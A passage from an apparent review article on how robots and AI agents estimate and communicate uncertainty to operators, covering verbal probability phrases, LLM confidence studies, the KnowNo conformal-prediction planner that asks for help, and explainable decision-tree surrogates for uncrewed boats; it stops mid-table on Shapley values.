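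Israelsen and Ahmed (2022), in *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment*, make the same condition explicit. A robot's assessment of its own limits is trustworthy only if it reflects how well the models, data and assumptions behind its decisions fit the task. *Dave...I can assure you...that it's going to be all right* (2017), a survey, describes a proposal to calculate a planning system's confidence from five components:

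- whether its model is valid
- how good or bad the outcome is likely to be
- how well its software solves the planning problem
- whether it has interpreted the user's commands correctly
- how it has performed in the past

At the time of the survey, researchers had developed measures for only the likely outcome and the quality of the solution. Neither measure would detect the broken sensor, which would be a problem with the validity of the model.

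A robot's confidence that it can do a task is different from its confidence that a building is safe. *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022) found in an online navigation experiment that reporting task confidence beforehand brought people's trust closer to the robot's actual ability and improved performance. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (2024) describes a simulated delivery task in which supervisors who received two such reports completed more runs on average than the other groups. An operator could use a task-confidence report to decide whether to send the robot, then use the confidence figures for individual buildings during the mission.

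Wang and colleagues proposed adding the possibility of a broken sensor to their robot's model, so that the software would lower its confidence in the camera each time the person found a gunman the camera had missed. A later version did learn from its errors over 45 buildings, using a method other than a POMDP. Gurney and colleagues report in *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* that people followed this robot's advice more often and made more correct decisions when it explained both its reasons and what it had learned than when it gave only its reasons or no explanation. The robot could learn because each assessment soon proved right or wrong. An underwater vehicle that mistakes a rock for a piece of equipment may never be corrected unless someone sends it back for another look.

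## Putting a model's probability into words

The reconnaissance robot stated its probability as a percentage. Other agents use words such as "probably", and some robots use pictures or movements. The operator may interpret any of these as a different probability from the one the software calculated.

### Uncertain, vague and ambiguous sentences

In robotics papers, "uncertain", "vague" and "ambiguous" often stand for the same thing. Sun, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Ambiguity in Human-Robot Interaction*, argue that this makes studies hard to compare, and they propose separate definitions. Uncertainty is incomplete knowledge, vagueness is a concept without a sharp boundary, and ambiguity is an expression with two or more distinct meanings. Their examples are instructions to a household robot, such as "Clean this table thoroughly", which is vague because nobody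 has defined "thoroughly". The same definitions work for what an agent tells an operator:

- "The vehicle may have entered Survey0" expresses uncertainty. The meaning is clear, but the agent lacks the data to tell whether it is true.
- "The vehicle is close to Survey0" is vague. The agent may know the distance to the metre, but the operator does not know what counts as close.
- "The vehicle has passed the buoy" is ambiguous if there are two buoys on the route.

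New data would resolve the uncertainty in the first sentence. The second needs a distance and the third needs the buoy's name, and the agent may already have both.

A sentence that expresses uncertainty can be both vague and ambiguous. In "The vehicle has probably entered Survey0", the word "probably" is vague. Changing the sentence to "low confidence that the vehicle has entered Survey0" may add an ambiguity, because the operator could take it to mean either that the vehicle is probably still outside or that the agent has little idea whether it has entered. Bartneck and Moltchanova (2020), in *Expressing uncertainty in Human-Robot interaction*, point to the same difficulty in "There is almost no chance that your autonomous vehicle avoids the collision", which gives the event a low probability but expresses great certainty about the outcome.

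### Two separate tests

The software's probability can be wrong, and the operator can misread a correct one. Designers can test for these two errors separately. They can check the software's calibration without any listeners, and they can ask people what probability they take from the wording, which doesn't require a robot.

Suppose the software is right 90% of the time when it calculates 90%, but the agent says "likely" and the operator takes that to mean 65%. The software is calibrated, but the operator will trust its reports too little. If the software is also miscalibrated, the two errors can cancel out. For example, if it is right only 65% of the time when it calculates 90%, the same operator ends up with the correct figure by luck, and correcting only the wording would make them overconfident.

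### How people read "likely"

The largest test of such wording comes from climate science. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, gives its probability phrases fixed meanings. For example, "very likely" means above 90% and "unlikely" means below 33%. Budescu, Por and colleagues tested these phrases on the public in 24 countries and 17 languages (*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*). Almost 11,000 people read eight sentences from the panel's reports and estimated the probability each one conveyed (Budescu, 2016, *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*). In every sample, participants read the phrases as closer to 50% than the panel intended.

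One group saw the sentences together with the panel's table of definitions. The other saw the numbers inside each sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". With words alone, 27% of people read the phrases as the panel meant them, compared with 40% with numbers, according to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, a news report on the study. People who saw the numbers also distinguished better between the phrases. An agent like MIRIAM, whose "medium" label covers 40% to 80%, should therefore include the range in the message, because a key in the manual is probably not enough.

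Most people gave an answer that didn't fit the range even when it was in front of them. One of the researchers told reporters that people's opinions affect how they interpret what they read. Another reason may be that the panel's definitions don't match ordinary usage. Budescu reports that its ranges for "very likely" and "very unlikely" are much narrower and more extreme than what people normally mean. His team derived new ranges from American answers and checked them against British and Australian ones. About 40% of the answers fitted the new ranges, compared with 26% for the panel's. Some of that gain may come from wider ranges, which are easier to match but less informative.

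Bartneck and Moltchanova ran a similar test with sentences about self-driving cars. They asked 297 native English speakers to turn 16 phrases into percentages and percentages into phrases. Given the phrase, a statistical model predicted a person's percentage exactly about half the time, and to within 10 points about 80% of the time. The typical error was still about 22 points, so some of the other predictions must have been very far off. Given the percentage, the model predicted the correct phrase only about a quarter of the time.

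Most people agreed on where to rank "almost certain", "better than even" and "almost no chance". The researchers conclude that the other phrases seem to reliably convey only whether the odds are above or below even. It made little difference whether the sentence was about avoiding a collision or causing harm.

"Probably not" was particularly ambiguous. For questions about certainty, the model predicted an answer of 30% if the phrase was in a sentence about driving and 70% if it stood alone. Some people may have meant that they were 70% certain the event would not happen. The researchers advise against negative phrases and recommend giving a number with the word, although they did not test that combination.

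### What language models know and what readers pick up

A language model writes by calculating probabilities for the next piece of text, and researchers can use these to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues compared that estimate with people's estimates in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024). For multiple-choice questions, they used the probability the model gave to its chosen answer. For trivia questions, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true". Participants saw the question and the model's written explanation, but not the probability, and estimated how likely the answer was to be correct.

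If you picked one correct and one wrong answer at random, the model's probability would be higher for the correct one about 75% to 78% of the time. Participants' estimates would be higher for the correct one only 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' ordinary explanations therefore conveyed very little of the useful information in the probabilities about which answers to doubt. Participants also overestimated how often the multiple-choice answers were right.

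In a second experiment, the researchers told the models to say that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", whatever their actual probability, and varied the length of the responses. People's estimates rose with each step up in stated confidence. They also rose with length, from bare statements of about nine words to explanations of around 100. But the long explanations did not help people tell correct answers from wrong ones. People did this 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% of the time with bare statements, which was not a meaningful difference.

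Steyvers and colleagues then selected the cases where the wording happened to match the model's probability, such as "not sure" for a low-probability answer. In these cases, people's estimates were better calibrated than with the ordinary explanations, and better at separating correct answers from wrong ones. This result is promising, but it comes from a simulation using answers the researchers already had. They did not test people with a model that always matched its wording to its probability.

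The matched wording did not improve the participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions. Most participants lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. An operator often has more options, such as checking the map or waiting for another report.

These experiments used GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a small version of GPT-4o. Newer models have since replaced all three, so the figures are weak evidence of how well current models judge their own answers. The effects of wording and length on readers are less likely to have changed.

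A developer can also ask a model how confident it is. Earlier research cited by Steyvers and colleagues found this less accurate than reading the model's probabilities directly, although it could give calibrated figures for short factual answers. With either method, a robot's operator needs to know what the figure refers to. A language model might be 95% confident that it has read the vehicle's log correctly, even though the last entry is too old to show where the vehicle is now. If the robot's own software has calculated a probability for the position, the agent should report that probability.

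### Confidence on a screen or in a movement

Schömbs, Pareek and colleagues (2024), in *Robot-Assisted Decision-Making*, compared two ways for a robot to show its confidence, a picture and a change in how it moved. Each of the 36 participants was told that some pills might be defective, then packed pill boxes alongside a robot arm. For each package, the robot indicated how confident it was in the pills it had packed, and the participant decided whether to ship the package or send it for more testing.

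Half the participants saw a phone screen on the arm with 100 pill-box icons. The robot's confidence determined how many were lit. For the other half, the arm hesitated when its confidence was low, hovering over a box for up to six seconds and moving it more slowly.

Participants who saw the arm hesitate shipped an average of 7.0 out of ten packages, while those who saw the screen shipped 4.7. Most people in the screen group set themselves a minimum level of confidence for shipping, often between 90% and 95%. People in the hesitation group tended to remember the robot as either confident or not. A strict minimum makes sense because shipping defective medicine is dangerous, and it is much easier to apply to a picture of 93 lit boxes than to a short pause.

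In one batch, the robot's confidence was 100% for every package, and the researchers counted shipping all ten as correct. Only seven of the 18 people in the screen group did so, compared with 12 of the 18 in the other group. Several people in the screen group said the constant 100% made them doubt the robot, which is a reasonable reaction to a sensor that always reports complete certainty. They couldn't check the robot's accuracy because nobody told them which pills were defective. Some also wanted to know how the robot calculated its confidence.

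After each batch, participants had to "estimate the average uncertainty (in %) of the robot", but the researchers treated the answers as estimates of its confidence. For the fully confident robot, answers from the screen group averaged 76% and varied widely. Some participants may have understood the display and answered 0% because they took the question literally. An agent that says "confidence" in one message and "uncertainty" in the next could cause the same confusion.

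Movement can also show what a robot is doing about its uncertainty. In *Anatomy of Uncertainty*, Bector, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) split the movement of a robot arm's tip into two parts. Movement along the line to the target shows how committed the robot is to the task, while movement around the target shows that it is looking for more information. They combined these with pauses and small shivers to animate an arm meant to look confident, curious, hesitant or fearful. The curious arm kept approaching but looked at the target from different sides, while the hesitant one stopped five times and backed away three times.

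Of 55 viewers, 47 recognised the confident arm, 29 the curious one, 34 the hesitant one and 38 the fearful one. Thirteen took the curious arm for hesitant, and 14 took the hesitant arm for fearful. Viewers saw all four animations together, so they could have matched some labels by elimination, as Bector and colleagues acknowledge.

Distinguishing curious from hesitant movements is useful because a robot that is gathering information may soon resolve its uncertainty without help, while one that cannot decide may need help, and a percentage alone does not show which is happening. But the designers chose these movements by hand, and the system does not yet calculate them from the robot's information. Movement also seems better at signalling low confidence than exact levels. When Schömbs and colleagues tested their hesitating arm on video beforehand, viewers recognised low confidence 90% to 100%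 of the time, but full confidence only 40% to 60% of the time.

These methods suit a robot that works beside people or appears on live video. The operator of an underwater vehicle sees only a marker on a map, which moves when a report arrives. If the vehicle paused or backed away to signal uncertainty, the movement would look like a lost connection or a fault and would waste battery power. A shaded area on the map would better show where the vehicle might be. One exploratory pilot study, *Perceiving uncertainty*, examined how a map display of uncertain seabed data could affect people planning routes for underwater vehicles.

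### One belief in five wordings

In this invented example, an underwater vehicle is on its way to an area called Survey0. It last reported its position 12 minutes ago, when it was 850 metres short of the area. At its planned speed of 1.25 metres per second, it would have travelled 900 metres since then and would now be just inside, but a current may have slowed it. The software calculates a 60% chance that it has arrived. The operator will release a second vehicle to join it only if that chance is at least 75%.

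| Message | What the operator can do | What the operator still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| "It is probably in Survey0." | Treat arrival as more likely than not | Whether the chance is at least 75% |
| "It is in Survey0 (medium confidence)." | Look up the label, which covers 40% to 80% in MIRIAM | Whether the chance is at least 75% |
| "There is a 60% chance that it is in Survey0." | Hold the second vehicle | What would make the answer more certain |
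| "There is a 60% chance that it is in Survey0, because the last report is 12 minutes old." | Hold the second vehicle and wait for a new report, or request one | Where the first vehicle is if it has not arrived |
| "It is most likely in Survey0 (60%). Otherwise, it is still on its way there (40%)." | Hold the second vehicle and plan for both positions | Why the agent is unsure |

An operator who reads "probably" as 80% would release the second vehicle too early. Bartneck and Moltchanova would expect people to choose "better than even" for a 60% chance. That phrase is less likely to mislead, but the operator still has to guess whether the chance is above 75%.

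The operator can see from the report's age that waiting may help. If the agent were unsure because two position sensors disagreed, the next report might contain the same disagreement, and the operator would need to do something else. Adding a reason makes the message longer, and Steyvers and colleagues found that people trust longer explanations more. That effect may matter less here because the reason points out a weakness in the evidence, but this would need testing. The figure also needs regular updates, since the vehicle keeps moving between reports.

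The probabilities of the ranked alternatives add up to 100%, which leaves none for other possibilities, such as the vehicle having aborted its mission and surfaced. Designers could decide how many alternatives to show by using conformal prediction, a statistical method for building lists that include the right answer at a chosen rate.

An agent can combine the last two messages: "60% in Survey0, 40% still on its way. Last report 12 minutes ago." The combined message is still short, and it gives the operator the possible positions and the reason for the uncertainty.

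### Workload and false precision

Messages about uncertainty give operators more to read and think about. When the robot arm's screen showed 100% confidence, six of the 18 people who saw it changed their decision about a package. Nobody did so with the arm that expressed confidence through movement. Schömbs and colleagues interpret this as a sign of more careful thought, but it could equally be indecision. They did not measure workload, so they cannot tell whether any extra thought was a burden.

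A message about uncertainty doesn't need to be long. The nine-word statements in the language-model experiments helped people recognise correct answers about as well as the long explanations, and a percentage alone improved decisions in the reconnaissance experiments. An agent could give the probability first and the reason when the operator asks. It could also leave out small doubts that would not change what the operator does.

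Operators can receive some of the explanation before the mission. Schäfer, Sipos and Müller-Birn, in *The AI is uncertain, so am I. What now?*, found that people were better at knowing when to rely on themselves if they received guidance about the system's capabilities as well as its uncertainty. This also somewhat improved the combined performance of the person and the system. Further analysis suggested that case difficulty affected performance more than people's skill with numbers did, which weakens the argument that percentages are too hard for most users.

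The other objection is that "60%" can sound more exact than it is. If the software has only a rough estimate of the current, the difference between 58% and 62% means nothing. Budescu notes that most people avoid exact figures for this reason when they communicate uncertainty. But replacing the number with "medium confidence" does not improve the estimate, and it gives the operator less information for judging how likely the statement is.

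Budescu recommends giving a range with each word and narrowing it when the evidence allows. "Likely" might normally mean 60% to 85%, but a writer with better data could put "likely (65%–75%)". The climate experiments support adding ranges to words, but they did not compare ranges with single percentages, so it is unclear which would work better for an operator. A range does show the operator when an estimate is too rough to base a decision on. If the operator needs at least 75% and the agent reports 50% to 80%, for example, the operator can see that it is worth waiting for another report.

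## KnowNo: a robot planner that asks when it is unsure

A robot can also express uncertainty by asking a question. The question shows the operator which alternatives the robot is considering, and the answer may resolve the uncertainty. Deciding when to ask is hard, because a robot that asks too rarely makes avoidable mistakes, and one that asks about everything leaves the planning to the operator.

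In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) proposed a rule, with a statistical guarantee, for deciding when a robot should ask for help. Their system, KnowNo (from "Know When You Don't Know"), uses a language model to plan the robot's actions.

### From an instruction to a question

In the paper's main example, someone tells a kitchen robot to "place the bowl in the microwave" when there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. The instruction doesn't specify which bowl, and the metal one could damage the microwave or start a fire. KnowNo handles the instruction in four steps:

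1. The language model receives a text description of the scene and the instruction, and writes four possible next actions. The software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and shuffles the list.
2. The software gives the list back to the model as a multiple-choice question and reads the probability of each letter as the answer.
3. It keeps every action whose probability reaches a threshold.
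4. If exactly one action remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

The multiple-choice format matters because language models tend to give long sentences lower probabilities than short ones, which would bias the scores against wordy actions. In one test, the robot asked for help every time when Ren and colleagues scored whole sentences, compared with 79% of the time when they scored answer letters.

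The software can turn the remaining actions into an ordinary question. For a robot sorting food onto plates by a person's taste, "put peanut butter in blue plate" and "put peanut butter in green plate" became "Do you like peanut butter or not?"

### How conformal prediction sets the threshold

The letter probabilities are not reliable by themselves, because a language model can give a high probability to a wrong action. Conformal prediction, the statistical method behind KnowNo, corrects for this by checking what probabilities the model gave to the correct actions in earlier cases.

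The designers collect *N* calibration cases and label the correct action in each. The score for a case is 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the correct action. The designers then choose an acceptable error rate, ε, and set the threshold *q* to the ⌈(*N* + 1)(1 − ε)⌉-th smallest score, where the brackets mean rounding up. In a new case, the software keeps every action with a probability of at least 1 − *q*.

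With 400 calibration cases and an error rate of 15%, *q* is the 341st smallest score. If a new case comes from the same source as the calibration cases, its score is equally likely to fall at any of the 401 ranks. The score is therefore no higher than *q* at least 341 times in 401, or about 85% of the time, and in those cases the correct action is on the list.

This 85% is an average over all the calibration sets the designers might have collected. A set that happened to contain too many easy cases would make *q* too small, and the software would drop the correct action from the list too often. Ren and colleagues therefore calibrated for a higher rate, so that they could be 99% sure that their set would give at least 85%. With 400 cases, that means calibrating for about 89%.

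Suppose *q* is 0.75, so an action needs a probability of at least 0.25 to stay on the list. In this invented case, shortened to four options, the model gives these probabilities:

| Action | Probability | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| Put the plastic bowl in the microwave | 0.48 | Yes |
| Put the metal bowl in the microwave | 0.38 | Yes |
| Put both bowls in the microwave | 0.09 | No |
| An option not listed here | 0.05 | No |

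Two actions remain, so the robot asks which bowl the person means. If the model had done better on the calibration cases, *q* might have been 0.55 and the cut-off 0.45. Only the action with the plastic bowl would then have remained, and the robot would have gone ahead without asking, even though the probabilities were the same.

An agent should not tell the operator that the plastic bowl has a 48% chance of being right, because the guarantee covers the list as a whole and the individual numbers are uncalibrated.

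A planner that is right 95% of the time at each of five independent steps gets all five right only about 77% of the time. For multi-step tasks, Ren and colleagues therefore gave each calibration task a single score, based on the step where the model assigned the correct action its lowest probability. The guarantee then covers the whole sequence of steps.

### The 2023 experiments

In simulation, a robot arm moved blocks and bowls around a table in response to unclear instructions. Ren and colleagues set a target of 85% success and ran 200 trials of each method in each of three settings. KnowNo came closest to the target overall. It asked for help 18% of the time when the instruction used an unusual name for something, such as "receptacle" for a bowl, 69% of the time when the instruction left out an exact position ("next to the green bowl"), and 79% of the time when it left out an exact number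 ("a few blocks").

The researchers then used real robots for two tasks. In one, an arm sorted toy food according to a person's tastes, which the instructions only partly revealed. In the other, a mobile robot fetched, stored and threw away items in an office kitchen. They compared KnowNo with a method called Simple Set, which takes the model's probabilities at face value and adds options to the list, most likely first, until their total passes a chosen level. They also tested a planner that never asked. These are the 2023 results:

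| Task and target | Method | Correct plans | Tasks completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food (75%) | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| | Never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen (85%) | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of trials |
| | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% of trials |
| | Never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |

The researchers adjusted Simple Set to plan as well as KnowNo, so the last column is the important comparison. KnowNo needed help 14 percentage points less often in both tasks, but it still asked at least once in 92% of the sorting trials.

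In the kitchen, the planner met its 85% target, but the robot completed only 76% of the tasks. The guarantee assumes that the text description of the scene is accurate and that the robot can carry out its plans, which Ren and colleagues call their main limitation. An operator who had asked for 85% would care about finished tasks, and would have received less than promised.

When the researchers replaced the language model with GPT-3.5, the new model favoured options labelled D and E over those labelled A and B. The planner still chose correctly 87% of the time, but it needed help in 86% of cases. A weak model therefore doesn't break the guarantee, because the threshold becomes more lenient and the person has to help more often.

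The experiments assumed that this person always answers correctly, so they don't show whether people understand the questions or choose well. The guarantee fails if the person picks the wrong option, even when the list contains the right one. In the poster experiment by Zaroukian and colleagues, people accepted more than half of the agent's wrong translations.

### Successors that account for failed actions

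The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes KnowNo as a statistical rule for seeking help, in contrast to an uncalibrated confidence threshold. Since KnowNo, researchers have applied calibrated thresholds to other things, including the robot's movements.

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) addresses the assumption that a robot can carry out any plan. The software takes several possible movements from the robot's controller, predicts the outcome of each, and describes it in words. A model that processes images and text then chooses between these descriptions and "none of the above", and conformal prediction determines which options to keep.

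If one movement remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks the person to clarify the instruction. If only "none of the above" remains, the robot treats the task as one it cannot do, asks the person to correct its movements, and learns from the corrections. Yuan and colleagues report a 30% improvement in ambiguous situations over earlier methods that chose between movements without calibration.

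*Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues, 2026) uses finished tasks to calibrate when a robot asks for help. The robot has no list of actions to choose from, because its model turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. A second, smaller model estimates how far each movement is from what an expert would do, and the robot asks for help when the estimate exceeds a limit. To set that limit, the researchers run test tasks at many limits and count the failures at each. They discard every limit that lacks strong statistical evidence of meeting the target for failures, then choose the remaining one that requires the least help.

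This procedure counts a dropped bowl as a failure, so it addresses the gap between correct plans and completed tasks in KnowNo's kitchen. In simulation, it raised success by an average of 9.2 to 11.2 percentage points over a system that never asks, and it met the target in most settings. Some of that gain came from the expert's own work. Its requests for help also convey less than KnowNo's, because the expert takes over the movement without receiving a list of alternatives.

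### When the new cases are different

Even when the guarantee holds, it covers only the average success rate across all instructions. Suppose 80 of 100 instructions are clear and 20 are vague. A planner that is right on 95% of the clear instructions and 45% of the vague ones is right 85 times in 100. It meets an 85% target but fails on most of the vague instructions, so an operator who mainly gives vague instructions would find the robot much less reliable.

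The guarantee also requires new cases to come from the same source as the calibration cases. If designers calibrated an underwater vehicle's planner on missions in calm water, they could not promise the same success rate in a strong current. The robot would give no sign of this, because it would keep producing lists of options and acting whenever only one remained.

*When Environments Shift* (2026) uses robust conformal prediction, which keeps the guarantee for any change up to a size chosen in advance. Choosing that size is difficult when nobody knows what the robot will meet. The method in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) reduced the loss of reliability in image-recognition tests, but it produced longer lists of possible answers, which would make a planner like KnowNo ask more questions.

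The promised success rate sometimes holds even when the robot's surroundings change. In *CoFineLLM*, Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025) calibrated a planner on simulated rooms containing keys, balls and boxes, then tested it on 80 missions in a miniature street with traffic cones, fire hydrants and cars. With help, it got 98.1% of the missions right, against a target of 95%. But the types of task were the same and the new grid was smaller. A comparison model completed 58.9% of missions without help in the street, up from 41.2% in the original rooms. This suggests that the new missions were easier, so a change that makes missions harder would be a better test.

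### A list does not give the reason

KnowNo's list shows the operator which options the robot is choosing between, but not why it is uncertain. If two bowls are on the list, the instruction may be ambiguous, in which case only the person can settle it. The camera software may have low confidence about which bowl is metal, in which case a closer look would help. Or the language model may be bad at this kind of question, as GPT-3.5 was when it favored certain answer letters. An operator who doesn't know the reason may answer a question that the robot could have resolved by itself.

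Yuan and colleagues' method distinguishes ambiguous instructions from tasks the robot can't do. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) takes a simpler approach for software agents. It prompts the language model to rate its uncertainty about the request, separately from its confidence in its chosen action, and to explain the rating. A rating of 0 means the request has exactly one correct solution, 0.5 means the model would have to guess a preference, and 1 means critical details are missing.

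A robot's conversational agent could give the operator such an explanation, for example "You didn't say which drawer." But the model produces both the rating and the explanation, so they can be wrong in the same way as its other answers. Both would need to be tested separately on cases where people know what information was missing.

### What a question costs

KnowNo keeps its lists of possible actions short on average, but it may still interrupt people often. When it cuts a list from four actions to two, it still has to ask which one to take. Ren and colleagues suggest that future versions could aim for as many one-item lists as possible.

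Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros reduced how often the robot needs help by training the language model to avoid longer lists of possible actions. Before training, their small model needed help at every step to meet a 95% target. Ordinary training on correct plans reduced this to 12.7% of steps, and adding a penalty for lists of more than one action reduced it to 9.7%. Most of the improvement came from making the model better at the task. Better models will still need to ask some questions, because training cannot reveal which of two drawers a person has in mind.

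*PACT* (2026) penalizes questions by dividing a robot's accuracy by 1 plus the average number of questions it asks per step. If each request for help in the 2023 kitchen experiment counts as one question, KnowNo's planner would score 0.87 / 1.67, or about 0.52. The planner that never asked would score higher, at 0.62, although it chose the wrong plan in 38% of cases. The score weights all questions equally and all mistakes equally. That may suit a robot helping with housework, but preventing a mistake with a metal bowl in a microwave justifies several questions.

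*Knowing When to Ask* (2026) describes a robot that weighs the burden of each question against its effect on the route. In one example, it has to carry medicine to an injured person past a fire, a net, smoke and a yellow box, and it doesn't know which it can get through. It never asks about the box, which is on none of its best routes. It asks about the fire and the smoke first and leaves the net for later, because the answer about the fire will probably make asking about the net unnecessary.

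A robot can sometimes resolve its uncertainty without asking a person. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) considers a robot that, after failing at a task, can ask a person, use its sensors again or act on its own diagnosis. The decision to ask depends on how accurate the robot's diagnoses were in tests. For a remote vehicle, a second sonar pass may be quicker than a question that has to wait for the acoustic link. The vehicle also needs a safe default in case no answer arrives, which KnowNo doesn't provide.

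### Asking about what the robot has learned

KnowNo asks what to do next. The robot in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) instead asks about the goals behind its actions. People show it the task by guiding its arm, and from these demonstrations it learns a reward function, a formula that scores a movement by how well it serves each of several aims.

Suppose a person shows a robot how to carry a cup of coffee across a table. The cup stays upright every time, but its distance from a laptop varies. The robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or was concentrating on the cup.

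The software measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations, then compares this with simulated demonstrations where the features that mattered are known. A language model removes features that are irrelevant to the task. The robot then names the feature that the person probably neglected, as in "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for more demonstrations. It gives extra weight to what these new demonstrations show about the laptop.

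In simulation, these targeted requests generally recovered the intended goals faster than requests about random features. Merker and colleagues then tested them with 12 people and a real robot arm. Each person gave demonstrations after three kinds of request: one with no guidance, one that followed a display of what the robot had learned, and one that named the uncertain feature.

Only the requests that named the feature improved the learned reward on average, by 0.021 on a scale where 1 is the gap between the best and worst test movements. The other two conditions made it slightly worse (−0.018 without guidance and −0.016 after the display). This small improvement depended on the extra weight. Without it, the demonstrations that followed an explanation also made the reward worse. When the researchers applied the weight to all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant.

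The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the explanations produced better demonstrations. They did influence what people attended to, since most people given an explanation reported concentrating on the feature the robot had named, whereas those who had watched the robot's movement often misjudged which feature was the problem. The explanation also justifies the extra weight, because the robot had asked the person to attend to a specific feature.

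Merker and colleagues expected explanations to reduce workload and to be the most popular option. But workload did not differ significantly, and five people preferred the explanation, five the display and two no guidance. Some liked having a concrete movement to correct, so a robot could reasonably offer both. The robot in this experiment always named the right feature because the researchers had chosen it in advance. A robot that named the wrong one would distract people from the real problem.

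A remote operator can't guide an underwater vehicle by hand, but could answer a question about its goals. The researchers suggest that a robot could ask whether a feature matters before it requests any demonstrations. A survey vehicle might ask whether saving battery matters more than covering the whole area, and the answer could guide many later decisions, including some it makes while out of contact with the operator.

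## Explaining changes of plan on surface vehicles in the Charles River

KnowNo's robots stop and wait for an answer when they are unsure, but a survey vehicle that meets an obstacle while out of contact has to change its plan by itself, and its operator finds out later. According to *Towards Explaining Autonomy with Verbalised Decision Tree States*, planners used to define a mission as a series of waypoints, but this no longer suits long and complex missions because nobody can predict everything that might happen. The paper adds that when a vehicle does something unexpected, the operator may trust it less and interrupt a mission that was going well.

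### How a list of reasons goes out of date

MIRIAM chose its "why" answers from a tree of reasons that Chiyah Garcia and colleagues built from an expert's commentary. Such a tree can become wrong within an hour of launch, because it has no entry for an event the expert never saw, such as the leak alarm in the earlier example or an obstacle on the way to a survey area.

Operators also sometimes ask a robot to change its goals or their order during a mission, according to SRPE's *Explainable AI and Autonomy for the Maritime Domain*, a project summary from a Scottish engineering research partnership. An agent that still works from the original plan might report that the vehicle is heading for its recovery point when it is on its way to a new survey area.

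Errors that follow a software update are harder to notice. For example, a vehicle that used to take a GPS fix before every survey might now take one only when its position estimate has become poor. Every reason on the agent's old list still occurs, so its answers look normal, but its rule for choosing between the reasons is wrong.

An expert can correct all of these errors once somebody notices them. In *A Surrogate Model Framework for Explainable Autonomous Behaviour*, Konstantinos Gavriilidis and three colleagues from Heriot-Watt and SeeByte tried to learn the reasons from data instead. They trained a surrogate model to predict what the vehicle's software will do, and used it to explain the vehicle's behaviour. If the software changes, developers can record new missions and retrain the model.

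The researchers tested this on two uncrewed boats, Heron and Philos, on the Charles River in Boston. Each boat ran SeeByte's Neptune together with a program from MIT that weighs competing behaviours. In the simulated missions, Heron carried out the objectives while Philos looked for obstacles and sent Heron information about anything not in the plan. Some obstacles were there from the start and others appeared during the mission.

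### From vehicle data to a sentence

The explanation software runs alongside the vehicle's software and does not alter it. It produces an explanation in five steps:

1. A listener program collects messages from the vehicle's software and reduces them to five features: whether a plan is ready, what the current objective is, what type of progress the vehicle is making, whether the objective is still the same, and whether the vehicle has found an obstacle.
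2. The surrogate model uses these features to predict which of six behaviours the vehicle is carrying out. The six are waiting, travelling to an objective, surveying, holding position, travelling on a replanned route and avoiding an obstacle.
3. The software calculates how much each feature contributed to the prediction.
4. It saves a structured record with four entries: the vessel, the behaviour, the cause and the time.
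5. A rule-based text generator turns the record into a sentence, such as "USV Philos is now transiting with a different trajectory to avoid an obstacle."

The researchers compared five kinds of model for the second step. A decision tree predicted the behaviour correctly 89.8% of the time, and a small neural network did so 89.9% of the time. They chose the tree because people can read its rules. It also trained in 25 seconds, compared with 148 seconds for the network.

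This method still depends on an expert. The researchers interviewed a specialist from SeeByte, drew a diagram of how the vehicle selects its behaviour, and used the diagram to decide which data to record. If the vehicle's choice depends on something the specialist left out, the listener will not collect it, so the model cannot learn it.

### Cause, replanning and "what if"

The researchers worked out three types of explanation with the specialist. One, the cause explanation, answers "Why did you do that?" by naming the behaviour, its purpose and what triggered it. Another, the replanning explanation, is used when something unexpected forces a change of plan, such as the vehicle having to stop in a new place for its own safety. The software writes a sentence for each new record, though operators may not want to hear about every change.

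For a "what if" explanation, the software could change one feature, such as whether the vehicle has found an obstacle, and run the model again.

The paper includes no answers to "what if" questions, and the model's five features rule out many useful ones. The model cannot answer "What if the battery runs low?" because the battery is not one of those features. The 2022 project description listed battery, location, speed and exclusion zones among the states the software could use, but the 2023 model uses none of them, except perhaps what can be inferred from the current objective.

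*Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) defines a counterfactual explanation slightly differently, as the smallest change to the input that would have produced a chosen outcome. For a vehicle that has left its track, the explanation might be "It would have stayed on its track if it had not met an obstacle." An operator who asks "why not" would probably find this kind of explanation more helpful, because they wouldn't have to guess which feature to change.

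### How Shapley values divide up a prediction

The researchers calculated each feature's contribution as a Shapley value, a measure from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. The calculation starts with no features, adds them one at a time, and measures how much each one changes the prediction. A feature's effect can depend on which others have already been added, so the calculation covers every possible order. The feature's Shapley value is its average change across those orders.

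As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a model uses two features, "obstacle found" and "type of progress", to predict whether the vehicle is avoiding an obstacle. It predicts a probability of 0.2 with neither feature, 0.7 with only "obstacle found", 0.3 with only "type of progress" and 0.9 with both.

| Order | Added by the obstacle | Added by progress |
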